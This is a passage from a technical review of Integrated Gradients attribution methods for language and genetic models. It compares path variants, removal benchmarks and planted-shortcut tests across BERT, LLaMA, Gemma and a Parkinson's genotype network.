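This equals the difference between the two IG scores from the baseline $(b_1,b_2)$. With replacements of (1, 1), the drops are 3 and 4, and the IG scores from that baseline are 2 and 3. With replacements of (−1, −1), the drops are 9 and 8, and the IG scores from that baseline are 3 and 2. Each baseline therefore gives the correct ranking in its own test and the wrong one in the other, although the model and the input are the same.

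The match is exact only in special cases like this one. But in any model, a removal test and IG that use the same reference vector both compare the input with that vector, so the test puts methods with a different baseline at a disadvantage.

### Paths that pass close to real words

Between 2021 and 2024, three studies tried to improve on IG for text by changing the path. They tested BERT and two related models, DistilBERT (a smaller version) and RoBERTa, mainly on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The data were single sentences from SST2, full reviews from IMDB and short extracts from Rotten Tomatoes. All three models are small and old by current standards, and they read a whole text at once instead of predicting the next word.

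Sanyal and Ren's Discretized IG builds a path backwards from each word to the baseline, which in their experiments is the padding token:

1. Find the nearest neighbours of the current word in the vocabulary.
2. Choose one of them as the anchor. The "greedy" rule takes the neighbour that needs the smallest correction in the next step. The "max-count" rule takes the one with the most coordinates already between the current word and the baseline.
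3. Correct the anchor. Coordinates between the current word and the baseline stay as they are. Any other coordinate takes a value one $m$-th of the way from the current word to the baseline, where $m$ is the number of steps.
4. Add the corrected vector to the path, make the anchor the current word and repeat.
5. Multiply the gradient at each point by the displacement to the next point, and add up the products.

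For example, let the word be (2, 3), the baseline (0, 0), the anchor (1, 4) and $m=10$. The anchor's first coordinate is between 0 and 2, so it stays the same. The second is outside 0 to 3, so it becomes 2.7, and the path passes through (1, 2.7).

Sanyal and Ren include the correction because they believe the sum approximates the integral only if no coordinate reverses direction along the path. Enguehard points out that the approximation also works when coordinates reverse direction.

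Uniform Discretized IG, by Sinha Roy and Kundu, keeps the path closer to the straight line. It places equally spaced points on the line between the mask token and the word, and looks for real words near each point. It then chooses and corrects an anchor by the same rules as Discretized IG, adds the midpoint of each pair of neighbouring points, and sums the gradients as before.

The table gives comprehensiveness from both studies, with the greedy version of Discretized IG.

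| Data | Model | IG, Sanyal and Ren | Discretized IG | IG, Sinha Roy and Kundu | Uniform Discretized IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | DistilBERT | 0.248 | 0.310 | 0.248 | 0.389 |
| SST2 | BERT | 0.237 | 0.292 | 0.237 | 0.293 |
| SST2 | RoBERTa | 0.222 | 0.218 | – | – |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | 0.182 | 0.319 | 0.209 | 0.365 |
| IMDB | BERT | 0.107 | 0.221 | 0.145 | 0.191 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 0.226 | 0.198 | – | – |
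| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | 0.208 | 0.257 | 0.208 | 0.273 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | 0.203 | 0.267 | 0.250 | 0.280 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | 0.149 | 0.148 | – | – |

Discretized IG beats IG in all six settings with BERT and DistilBERT and in none with RoBERTa. Sanyal and Ren claim a consistent advantage over all rival methods in eight of the nine settings. Their claim holds for log-odds if one picks the better of the two anchor rules in each setting. It fails for sufficiency, because multiplying the input by its gradient does better than discretized IG with either rule for BERT on all three datasets.

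The paper attributes the improvement to points closer to real words, but its own control experiments give this explanation mixed support. On IMDB with DistilBERT, the log-odds score (lower is better) improved from −0.446 with IG to −0.878 with the better rule. Anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary reached −0.834, about 90% of the gain, so the search for a good anchor contributed little. With RoBERTa on IMDB, the max-count path was closest to real words but had the worst score, −0.470, while the straight line was furthest away and had the best, −0.733.

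Some of the gain may come from integration error. Adding steps to Discretized IG makes the path longer instead of filling it in, so the completeness gap grew from 4.9% with 30 steps to 11% with 300. Inserting midpoints does fill in the path, and three rounds of this cut the gap to 1.9% on SST2 with DistilBERT. But the log-odds score also weakened from −1.259 to −1.181, which removed a quarter of the lead over IG.

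Uniform Discretized IG's lead may come partly from its mask baseline, because the IG results on SST2 match Sanyal and Ren's padding results to the third decimal for both models and all three measures. Sinha Roy and Kundu also tested BERT on 950 question-answer pairs from SQuAD, removing the top-scoring half of the tokens. Comprehensiveness was only slightly higher with Uniform Discretized IG than with IG, at 0.742 versus 0.732 for the start of the answer and 0.751 versus 0.738 for its end. Discretized IG did slightly worse than IG.

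The median completeness gaps lie between 15% and 31% for Uniform Discretized IG and between 30% and 110% for Discretized IG. With gaps this large, many of the computed scores differ substantially from the exact integrals on those paths. The method can still do well in a removal test, because the test only requires the scores to rank the inputs in a useful order.

At 30 steps, Discretized IG takes about twice as long as IG, and Uniform Discretized IG takes about six times as long. Sinha Roy and Kundu also ran their method, Uniform Discretized IG, with 10 steps, which takes as long as IG with 60. On Rotten Tomatoes with BERT, the 10-step version reached a comprehensiveness of 0.285, compared with 0.280 for the 30-step version and 0.242 for IG.

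### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard's objection to IG is that moving all the words at once can change the meaning of the sentence. Sequential IG therefore moves one word and keeps the rest fixed:

1. Replace the first word by the mask token and leave all other words unchanged.
2. Move that word's embedding in a straight line from the mask to its actual value, and collect the gradients.
3. Add up the word's scores over the embedding dimensions, with their signs.
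4. Repeat for every other word, then divide all the scores by a common factor.

The scores do not add up to the output difference for the whole text, because the method counts joint effects more than once. Enguehard ran Sequential IG with 50 steps on all three models and all three datasets. The values below are averages of the published comprehensiveness over the nine combinations.

| Method | Padding baseline | Mask baseline |
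|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.194 | 0.386 |
| Discretized IG | 0.245 | 0.269 |
| Sequential IG | 0.393 | 0.413 |

With the mask, Sequential IG beats IG in seven of the nine combinations, but its average lead is only 0.027, and switching IG from padding to the mask makes about seven times as much difference. Discretized IG loses to plain IG when both start from the mask, so Enguehard doubts that closeness to real words matters much and concludes that preserving the sentence's meaning is key.

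A simpler explanation for the results is that Sequential IG ranks words by the effect of removing them, so it should do well in a removal test whether or not its intermediate sentences keep their meaning. Before the final rescaling, a word's exact Sequential IG score equals the drop in the output when the mask replaces that word. Comprehensiveness measures the drop in the predicted probability when several words are removed.

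Direct masking would also take much less computation. For a 25-word sentence, it needs 26 evaluations of the model, one for the full sentence and one for each masked word, while Sequential IG with 50 steps needs 1,250 gradients. Enguehard did not include direct masking in the comparison, so the experiments do not show whether the integration improves on masking alone.

The main practical drawback of Sequential IG is its running time. On one graphics processor, explaining 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days for BERT or RoBERTa, compared with about an hour for all of SST2. Using fewer steps reduces the time. On SST2 with BERT, Sequential IG with 10 steps reached a comprehensiveness of 0.373, while IG with 250 steps took about the same time and reached 0.352. IG had already reached 0.345 with 50 steps, so the added accuracy from more steps hardly changed its ranking of the words.

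### Generative models: the Jacobian Scopes benchmark

Most current language models generate text by predicting one token after another. *Jacobian Scopes* tested IG on six such models, two sizes from each of the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families. The largest has four billion parameters.

The benchmark uses 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA contains story excerpts whose last word a reader can guess only from the wider context. IWSLT2017 pairs German sentences from recorded talks with English translations, and the model has to predict the last token of the translation. The main test replaces the top-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors.

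IG runs from a zero baseline with 20 steps, while the other methods need only one gradient calculation each. Input × Gradient multiplies each embedding by the gradient of the correct token's logit. The paper's own Semantic Scope uses the length of that gradient alone. Fisher Scope replaces the logit with the direction in the final hidden vector that most affects the next-token probabilities as a whole. Temperature Scope instead uses the length of the hidden vector, which governs how strongly the model concentrates probability on a few tokens. Neither of these last two methods uses the correct token.

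On LLaMA-3.2 3B with LAMBADA, IG has an AOPC of −0.69, compared with −1.12 for the simpler Input × Gradient and −0.23 for random removal. IG's improvement over random removal is about half that of Input × Gradient. The table gives results for all models, including a second test that replaces the removed tokens with padding.

| Model | Data | IG, zeros | Input × Gradient, zeros | Fisher Scope, zeros | IG, padding | Input × Gradient, padding | Fisher Scope, padding |
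|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | LAMBADA | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.32 | −1.36 | −1.61 | −1.69 |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | Translation | −1.04 | −1.04 | −1.08 | −1.27 | −1.46 | −1.53 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | LAMBADA | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.17 | −0.77 | −1.32 | −1.37 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | Translation | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.80 | −0.70 | −1.02 | −1.05 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | LAMBADA | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.77 | −2.06 | −2.06 | −2.11 |
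| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Translation | −1.36 | −1.35 | −1.38 | −2.08 | −2.09 | −2.11 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | LAMBADA | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.41 | −1.80 | −1.81 | −1.86 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Translation | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.15 | −1.80 | −1.80 | −1.85 |
| Gemma-3 1B | LAMBADA | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.67 | −0.81 | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Gemma-3 1B | Translation | −0.87 | −1.36 | −1.39 | −1.02 | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Gemma-3 4B | LAMBADA | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.81 | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.52 |
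| Gemma-3 4B | Translation | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.20 | −0.42 | −0.43 | −0.46 |

IG beats random removal in every row, but Fisher Scope beats IG in eleven of the twelve rows with zeros. The paper also compared the best Scope with the best other method in each row, passage by passage, and the Scope had a significant advantage in ten rows. This procedure somewhat favors the new methods, because it picks the best methods using the same passages on which it then compares them, and it picks from three Scopes but only two other methods (apart from random removal).

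Fisher and Temperature Scope do well even though neither uses the correct answer, whose probability the test measures. The paper concludes that likely predictions depend on the same tokens that move the whole distribution. The methods may instead do well because removing the tokens they score highly disrupts prediction in general. For example, removing the word just before the gap could disrupt the prediction of almost any next word. Recording whether other plausible answers lose as much probability as the correct one would help separate the two explanations.

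### Ranking by length instead of signed sum

For both IG and Input × Gradient, the benchmark ranks tokens by the length of each token's score vector instead of the signed sum of its entries, so positive and negative scores within a token don't cancel.

Length also doesn't show whether a token raises or lowers the probability of the answer. If the top-ranked token is evidence against the correct word, removing it worsens the AOPC, even though the method correctly found a token the model uses. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about signed token scores.

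The results for Qwen2.5 suggest how much this could matter. IG and Input × Gradient differ by at most 0.01 there, in both tests and for both model sizes. Normalisation layers offer a possible reason. Suppose the output stays the same when all embeddings shrink to a fraction $\alpha$ of their size, at every sampled point. The gradient at such a point is then $1/\alpha$ times the gradient at the actual input, and the 20-step sum gives

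$$x_i\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}\cdot\frac1{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\frac{20}{k}\approx 3.6\;x_i\,\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i} .$$

IG would then be a constant multiple of Input × Gradient and would rank tokens identically. Because shrinking the input would not change the output, the signed token scores would also sum to zero and account for none of the output's difference from the baseline. Residual connections make exact invariance unlikely, but measuring the completeness gap would show how close these models come to it.

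### IG's one significant win

On translation with Gemma-3 4B, IG scores −1.34 and the best Scope scores −1.20. The average difference is 0.145 (95% confidence interval 0.112 to 0.178), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. *Jacobian Scopes* suggests that Gemma-3's architecture may be responsible, since most of its attention layers attend only to nearby tokens.

IG's lead disappears when padding replaces the removed tokens. IG then scores −0.42, Input × Gradient −0.43 and Fisher Scope −0.46. Temperature Scope moves from last among the gradient methods (−0.99) to first (−0.48). Both tests use the same architecture, so any explanation of IG's win must also account for the replacement.

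IG's zero baseline matches the zero replacement, which may have helped. But the match cannot fully explain the result, because IG has the same advantage in the other eleven rows and does not win there. On LAMBADA with Gemma-3 1B, IG even does better against Input × Gradient without the match, trailing by 0.87 when inputs are replaced with zeros but tying when they are replaced with padding.

The padding test also has weaknesses. On translation with Gemma-3 1B, random removal scores −0.85 and the best method only −1.04, so most of the effect comes from inserting padding, regardless of where. The paper says it avoids start and end markers as fillers because they can act as attention sinks, but Qwen's padding token is also its end-of-text marker. For Gemma, then, the ranking of methods depends heavily on the replacement, and neither test is clearly the right one.

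### Controlling how much text each test keeps

Some tests use the scores themselves instead of only their order. In "soft" tests, the tester keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score, which must lie between 0 and 1, and otherwise sets it to zero. Let $d_{\text{keep}}$ be the resulting change in the model's next-token probabilities, and $d_0$ the change when every embedding is zero. A second run keeps each token with a probability of one minus its score, which tends to remove the important tokens and changes the output by $d_{\text{remove}}$. The two measures are

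$$\text{soft sufficiency}=\frac{\max(0,\,d_0-d_{\text{keep}})}{d_0},\qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness}=\frac{d_{\text{remove}}}{d_0}.$$

Higher values are better for both. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) show that this comparison is unfair because a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text. On IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1 8B, IG kept 18 words on average and random scores kept 80. The test then ranked random scores above IG, with a soft sufficiency of 0.132 compared with 0.089.

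Their correction raises all the scores to a common power, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 of three words on average. Their square roots are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 1.6 words on average without changing the order. Repeating the test for $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 gives a curve for each method, and the area under it is the final result.

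Huang and Chan applied the corrected test to Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, running IG with 16 steps on two sentiment datasets, one yes/no question dataset and two open-ended text datasets. On soft sufficiency, IG averaged 0.504 on one model and 0.458 on the other, compared with 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores. On soft comprehensiveness, IG beat random scores on one model (0.864 to 0.779) and tied with them on the other (0.499). On Llama-3.1 70B, IG again beat random scores on sufficiency, but its comprehensiveness of 0.366 was the lowest of all eight methods, below the 0.377 for random scores.

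Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average comprehensiveness on all three models. Its lead is somewhat less convincing because Huang and Chan used the same measures to choose its number of layers for each dataset and model. The controlled test also still relies on zero vectors. Some of its comprehensiveness values exceed 2, meaning that removing part of the text disturbed the output more than twice as much as removing all of it.

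They also ran conventional tests on the three classification datasets. Deletion removes tokens in order of importance, 5% at a time, and records how often the predicted class flips. Insertion starts without the text and restores the most important tokens first, so fewer flips are better. The results are averages over the datasets.

| Method | Llama 8B, deletion (higher is better) | Llama 8B, insertion (lower is better) | Mistral 7B, deletion | Mistral 7B, insertion |
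|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.238 | 0.224 |
| IG | 0.245 | 0.153 | 0.252 | 0.152 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.265 | 0.144 | 0.260 | 0.143 |
| Attention weights | 0.276 | 0.152 | 0.302 | 0.143 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.150 | 0.283 | 0.162 |

IG is far better than random at insertion but only slightly better at deletion. On both sentiment datasets with Llama 8B, its deletion result is worse than random, and the average is better than random only because of the yes/no questions.

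Value Zeroing, which directly measures the effect of setting a token's representation to zero, ranks first in deletion on Llama 8B. Huang and Chan note that if the test measured changes in probability, such a method should in theory be the upper limit for deletion, because it already measures the effect of zeroing. This is a clear example of the replacement problem. Value Zeroing is also slow, taking 45 seconds per IMDB review on Llama 8B, compared with 6.5 seconds for IG and 0.6 for Input × Gradient.

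### Where the rankings agree and conflict

On generative models, the results of both benchmarks give little reason to prefer IG to Input × Gradient, which takes a fraction of the compute. Input × Gradient does better in seven of the twelve zero-replacement rows in *Jacobian Scopes* and ties in two. It also does better on both models in Huang and Chan's averages for deletion and insertion. Results on the corrected soft tests are less uniform, with IG ahead on comprehensiveness for one smaller model and on sufficiency for the 70B model.

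On BERT-type classifiers, the ranking is nearly reversed. IG beats Input × Gradient on comprehensiveness in eight of Sanyal and Ren's nine settings and, with a mask baseline, in all nine of Enguehard's. It is too early to attribute the reversal to the type of model, because the studies also computed IG differently. The classifier studies used padding or mask baselines, at least 30 steps and signed sums, while *Jacobian Scopes* used a zero baseline, 20 steps and vector lengths.

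Removal results also differ between the two generative benchmarks. Removing IG's top tokens has far more effect than removing random ones in *Jacobian Scopes*, but often no more effect in Huang and Chan's sentiment tests. The tasks may explain the difference. The last word of a story can depend on one name earlier in the passage, so removing that name ruins the prediction. A long review expresses its sentiment in many places, and removing a few strong words leaves enough evidence for the same answer. This would also explain why IG does better on tests that keep its top words than on tests that remove them.

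These studies use different baselines, replacements, step counts and token scores, so their results cannot show which of these choices causes the reversal. Testing every combination on one generative model would show this. With two options for each choice, that takes sixteen runs per dataset, and the two scoring rules can share the same gradients.

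## Tests with planted features whose importance is known

The results of removal tests depend on what replaces the removed word. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which features matter. They alter the training data so that a chosen word determines the label, train a model on it, and check that the model has learned the rule. They then test whether an attribution method ranks that word first.

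Sarpong and Commey note that human annotations of important words cannot provide the same standard. People mark the evidence they would use themselves, but the model may use something else.

### When a planted feature is a valid standard

A model can ignore a planted feature if other features predict the label equally well. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found this weakness in an earlier test that used pictures of dogs and birds, where the background always matched the animal. A network trained on these pictures was accurate with only the background, only the animal, or both. An explanation that highlighted the animal could therefore have been correct, but the earlier test counted it as an error.

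Their remedy is to weaken the original evidence. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then plant a feature that matches the new label. A model that ignores the planted feature has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$. When $r=0.5$, this limit is 50%, so a model that reaches 95% must be using the planted feature.

A model can also rely on the absence of a feature. Suppose positive images carry a watermark at the top and negative images carry one at the bottom. The model may predict "negative" because the top edge is empty, and a correct explanation would then highlight that empty region. Zhou and colleagues therefore accept attribution scores in either location.

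### Planted words in BERT and an LSTM

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) presented the best-known planted test for text in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* They added made-up tokens, A and B, to the vocabulary and used them to build three kinds of shortcut. In the single-token version, A means label 0 and B means label 1. In the context version, A and B have these meanings only if a third made-up token also appears. In the ordered version, both A and B appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

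They created each planted example by taking a text from a real dataset, inserting the tokens at random positions and setting the label according to the shortcut, regardless of what the text said. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that neither token alone reliably predicted the label. The datasets were SST2, IMDB and a collection of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them labelled toxic. The models were BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text word by word.

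The models trained with planted shortcuts averaged more than 99.9% accuracy on test texts that all contained a shortcut, and the lowest result was 99.7%. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label.

These checks are conclusive for single tokens but not for the context shortcut. Every text in the planted test set contains the third token, so a model that ignored it and used only A and B would also score 100%. The single tokens in ordinary training texts should discourage this, but the reported accuracies do not rule it out.

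Precision is the share of planted tokens that a method ranks at the top, meaning first for single tokens and in the first two positions for pairs. A random ranking scores at most 0.10. Bastings and colleagues describe eight configurations of IG, which vary in the output explained (probability or logit), the starting point (zero or a mask token) and the number of steps (100 or 1,000). The LSTM has no mask token, so the unknown-word token takes its place. The table averages the published precision over the three kinds of shortcut, with 100 steps for IG. LIME, included for comparison, hides random sets of words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions.

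| Method | LSTM, SST2 | LSTM, IMDB | LSTM, toxicity | BERT, SST2 | BERT, IMDB | BERT, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, logit, zero | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| IG, logit, mask or unknown | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| IG, probability, zero | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| IG, probability, mask or unknown | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
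| Input × Gradient | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

On the LSTM, IG computed on logits from a zero baseline has the highest average of any method tested, 0.88. On BERT, the same configuration falls to 0.44, while ranking tokens by the length of a single gradient reaches 0.98. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this.

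### How far the verdict depends on configuration

A padding baseline widens the range of results further. In IMDB reviews where a single made-up word determines the label, IG on BERT ranks that word first in 99% of cases with a mask baseline and logits. The figure drops to 59% with a zero baseline, and to 28% with a padding baseline and logits or 21% with padding and probabilities. A researcher who tried only one of these setups could report that IG almost always finds the deciding word or that it usually misses it.

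With logits, the mask baseline does better than the padding baseline in eight of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut on BERT. This agrees with Enguehard's removal tests, and here the result can't be due to a replacement token that favours the mask. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 changes little, except for the context shortcuts in SST2 and IMDB with a mask baseline and probabilities, where precision rises from 0.37 to 0.48 and from 0.34 to 0.47 respectively.

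The choice between probability and logit affects only IG. If $f$ is the logit and $\sigma(f)$ the probability, then

$$\nabla\sigma(f)=\sigma(f)\,\big(1-\sigma(f)\big)\,\nabla f .$$

The factor in front is the same for all tokens at any one point, so a method that takes a single gradient ranks them the same with or without it. The factor changes along a path, and IG with probabilities gives most weight to the part where the model's prediction is uncertain.

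From a zero baseline, however, IG on BERT gives the same precision for both outputs and matches Input × Gradient to the second decimal in all nine combinations. Layer normalisation could explain both matches, as it might for Qwen2.5 in *Jacobian Scopes*. If Bastings and colleagues scaled BERT's embeddings before the first normalisation, the later layers received almost the same vectors at every sampled point, and the sum missed the steep start of the path. The LSTM, which has no normalisation at its input, shows no such match.

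If this explanation is right, the zero-baseline results for BERT reflect a failure of numerical integration, and the exact scores might have done better or worse. The completeness gap would show whether the integration failed, but the paper does not report it. The mask-baseline results don't have this problem, and they are still well below the results for the gradient's length. All the figures come from one training run per model, so small differences between configurations may be due to chance.

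### A path through the genotypes of real people

Researchers can plant features in genetic data to test IG's path as well as its baseline. Niwarthana and colleagues do this and also run experiments on real patient data. They call their path a cohort path because it passes through the genotypes of people in the training data.

The cohort has 217 people, 157 with Parkinson's disease and 60 without, who contributed 403 brain scans. One part of the network processes the scan, another the genetic variants, and attention combines the two. Before comparing explanations, the paper tests whether treating genotypes flexibly improves the network. The full model has an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.732, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A version whose genotype part is linear in the number of copies of each variant reaches 0.681 ($p=0.014$), and one with no genetic data reaches 0.664.

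The evidence for this gain is weaker than the p-value suggests. The test set is a tenth of the cohort, or about 22 people, so the AUC would normally be uncertain by roughly 0.2 in either direction. The paper reports an interval of only 0.68 to 0.78 without explaining why it is so narrow.

The comparison also does not isolate interactions between variants, because a single variant can have a nonlinear effect, for instance if one copy raises the risk as much as two. The linear version cannot represent this, but a model that adds up one nonlinear effect per variant can, and in that model every path gives the same scores. The completeness gap of 0.29 that direct removal left is better evidence of interactions, because an additive model would leave no gap.

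The method builds its path as follows:

1. Connect each training genotype to its five nearest neighbours, measuring distance by the number of variants at which two people differ.
2. Choose a healthy person at random as the baseline and add the person to be explained to the graph.
3. Remove everyone who differs from these two people at a variant where the two agree. This is the betweenness constraint.
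4. Find the shortest route through the remaining people, or use a direct line if there is none.
5. Integrate the gradient along each segment of the route, in embedding space, and add up the scores of each variant.
6. Repeat with other healthy baselines and average the results.

The betweenness constraint prevents a variant from changing along the route and then changing back. Without the constraint, a variant that is the same at both ends could still get a score. Averaging reduces the influence of any one baseline or route.

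The toy model with output $e_1e_2$ shows how the cohort can affect an explanation. Suppose the data include someone with only the first feature, (2, 0), but nobody with only the second. The path from (0, 0) to (2, 3) then runs through (2, 0). On the first segment $e_2$ is zero, so the first feature scores 0, and on the second segment the second feature scores 6. If the data instead included (0, 3) but not (2, 0), the scores would be 6 and 0, even though the model is unchanged and is symmetric in the two features. Niwarthana and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not preserve symmetry for this reason.

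### How dense the cohort must be

The constraint is very demanding. A patient and a baseline differ at 612 of the 1,654 variants on average, and anyone on the route must match them at the other 1,042. Even a patient's nearest neighbour differs from them at 198 variants on average, and all of these would have to be among the 612. The training set contains only about 150 people, so probably few qualify. The paper reports an average of 4.1 segments per route but not how often the method fell back on the direct line, which passes through no real people.

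The paper states no minimum density and instead divides the distance to the nearest neighbour by the distance to the baseline, which gives 198/612, or 0.32. When this ratio is near 1, nobody in the cohort is much closer to the patient than the baseline is, and the method has no advantage over a direct line. Niwarthana and colleagues concede that a low ratio does not guarantee that a route exists.

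### Two removal tests with opposite biases

For the real patients the deciding variants are unknown, so the paper uses two removal tests. The first resets the top-ranked variants to their reference state one by one and leaves the others unchanged. This can create genotypes that nobody has, and it favours methods that score variants separately. The second replaces each altered genotype with the nearest one in the cohort, which favours the cohort path. Niwarthana and colleagues treat the first test as their main evidence.

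Both tests plot the prediction as more variants are removed (deletion) or restored (insertion), and measure the area under the curve. The comparison includes expected gradients, which average over real baselines, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by mixing the patient's values with other people's.

| Method | Reset variants, deletion (lower is better) | Reset variants, insertion (higher is better) | Nearest real genotype, deletion | Nearest real genotype, insertion |
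|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Expected gradients | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| KernelSHAP, variants drawn independently | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Discretized IG | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Direct removal of each variant | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| KernelSHAP, real genotypes | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Cohort path | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

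The cohort path clearly beats IG in both tests, but in the first it ties with KernelSHAP on deletion and does slightly worse on insertion. Direct removal, which uses no path, is only 0.01 behind. The paper marks significant differences from IG but not between the leading methods, so their ranking is uncertain.

The result of the second test can also depend partly on variants that have nothing to do with the ranking. A patient's nearest neighbour differs at about 198 variants, so replacing a genotype that has lost twenty variants can change many others that the method never selected.

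In the second test, an ablation suggests that the route through real genotypes does matter. Removing the requirement to pass through them raises the deletion area from 0.35 to 0.42, while using one baseline instead of several raises it only to 0.37.

### Stability and planted variants

The cohort path's completeness gap is about as small as ordinary IG's, but its scores are much more stable. The average rank correlation between scores from five training seeds is 0.83 for the cohort path, compared with 0.52 for IG, 0.71 for discretized IG, 0.74 for KernelSHAP with real genotypes and 0.79 for direct removal. When the researchers switched between five healthy baselines, the ranks of the top 100 variants typically shifted by about 120 places for the cohort path and 260 for IG (variances of 14,800 and 68,400).

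Stability across seeds is useful in a tool for finding disease variants, but it is not evidence of faithfulness. Models trained with different seeds may rely on different variants, and a faithful method would show any such difference. The cohort path also uses the same people whichever model it explains, which alone could make its scores more similar across seeds.

The planted test addresses faithfulness more directly. Niwarthana and colleagues generated artificial people from real human chromosomes, which preserves the natural correlations between neighbouring variants. They chose 30 variants to determine the disease. In one version the variants' effects add up, and in the other the variants have curved effects and interact in pairs. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a method ranks all 30 variants first and about 0.018 for a random ranking.

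| Method | Interacting, 200 people | Interacting, 500 | Interacting, 2,000 | Additive, 500 | Additive, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Discretized IG | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Direct removal | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| KernelSHAP, real genotypes | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Cohort path | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

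When effects are additive, the methods perform almost equally well, as theory predicts for a model that has learned an additive function. When there are interactions, the cohort path performs best at every size and IG performs worst. The ranking is the same if variants almost perfectly correlated with a planted one also count as correct.

With 200 people, even the best result is only 0.19, and the real training set is smaller. Niwarthana and colleagues therefore regard their rankings for real patients as weak evidence about any single variant. They also treat the overlap with known Parkinson's genetics only as a consistency check. Six of the cohort path's top 100 variants are catalogued Parkinson's variants, compared with three for IG and 1.7 expected by chance.

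A more basic problem is that the trained networks may not use the planted variants, even though those variants determine the disease in the data. Bastings and colleagues used accuracy to check that their models relied on the planted features, but the genotype paper reports no accuracy for its artificial data. A network trained on 200 people may have learned few of the 30 variants, and a faithful method would then rank the others low. Comparing the methods is still informative because they explain the same networks. But a method that draws on the cohort could find more of the true causes without describing the network better.

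### From planted shortcuts to natural evidence

A planted shortcut usually dominates the prediction, so it is easy to find even with inaccurate scores. Suppose a planted word adds 5 to the logit, and twenty ordinary words add between 0.1 and 0.5 each. If unsupported points on the path shift every score by up to 1 in either direction, the planted word still scores at least 4 and the others at most 1.5, so the method passes the test. In a text without the planted word, the same errors would be larger than the differences between the words, and the ranking would be mostly noise.

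A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. If IG misses the only word that determines the label, that configuration of IG cannot be trusted to find weaker evidence in the same model.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used less extreme shortcuts. They inserted actors' names into two-sentence film reviews and trained GPT-2, a small generative model from 2019, as a classifier. One name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, and together they appeared in 0.3% of the training texts. Inserting the "negative" name into positive reviews still lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%.

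They then compared each method's scores for the planted name with its scores for a random name in the same reviews. IG separated the two less well than LIME and the paper's own method, which traces scores through selected attention heads. In reviews without planted names, they counted how many strongly positive or negative words each method placed among its top five. IG found 16, and the other two methods found 29 each. These counts concern plausibility, since nobody knows which of those words GPT-2 used. The paper doesn't report the baseline or step count it used for IG, and on BERT those choices could move the result from near failure to near success.

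Natural evidence can also be spread over many words. Zhou and colleagues tested this by assigning labels to beer reviews at random and then changing every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. Their model reached 97% accuracy, so it must have used the articles. Yet these words received only 8.6% of the attention weight, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the text. The experiment did not include IG, but it shows a limit of this test design. Any one article reveals the label, so the test shows that the articles matter as a group, but not how much each one matters.

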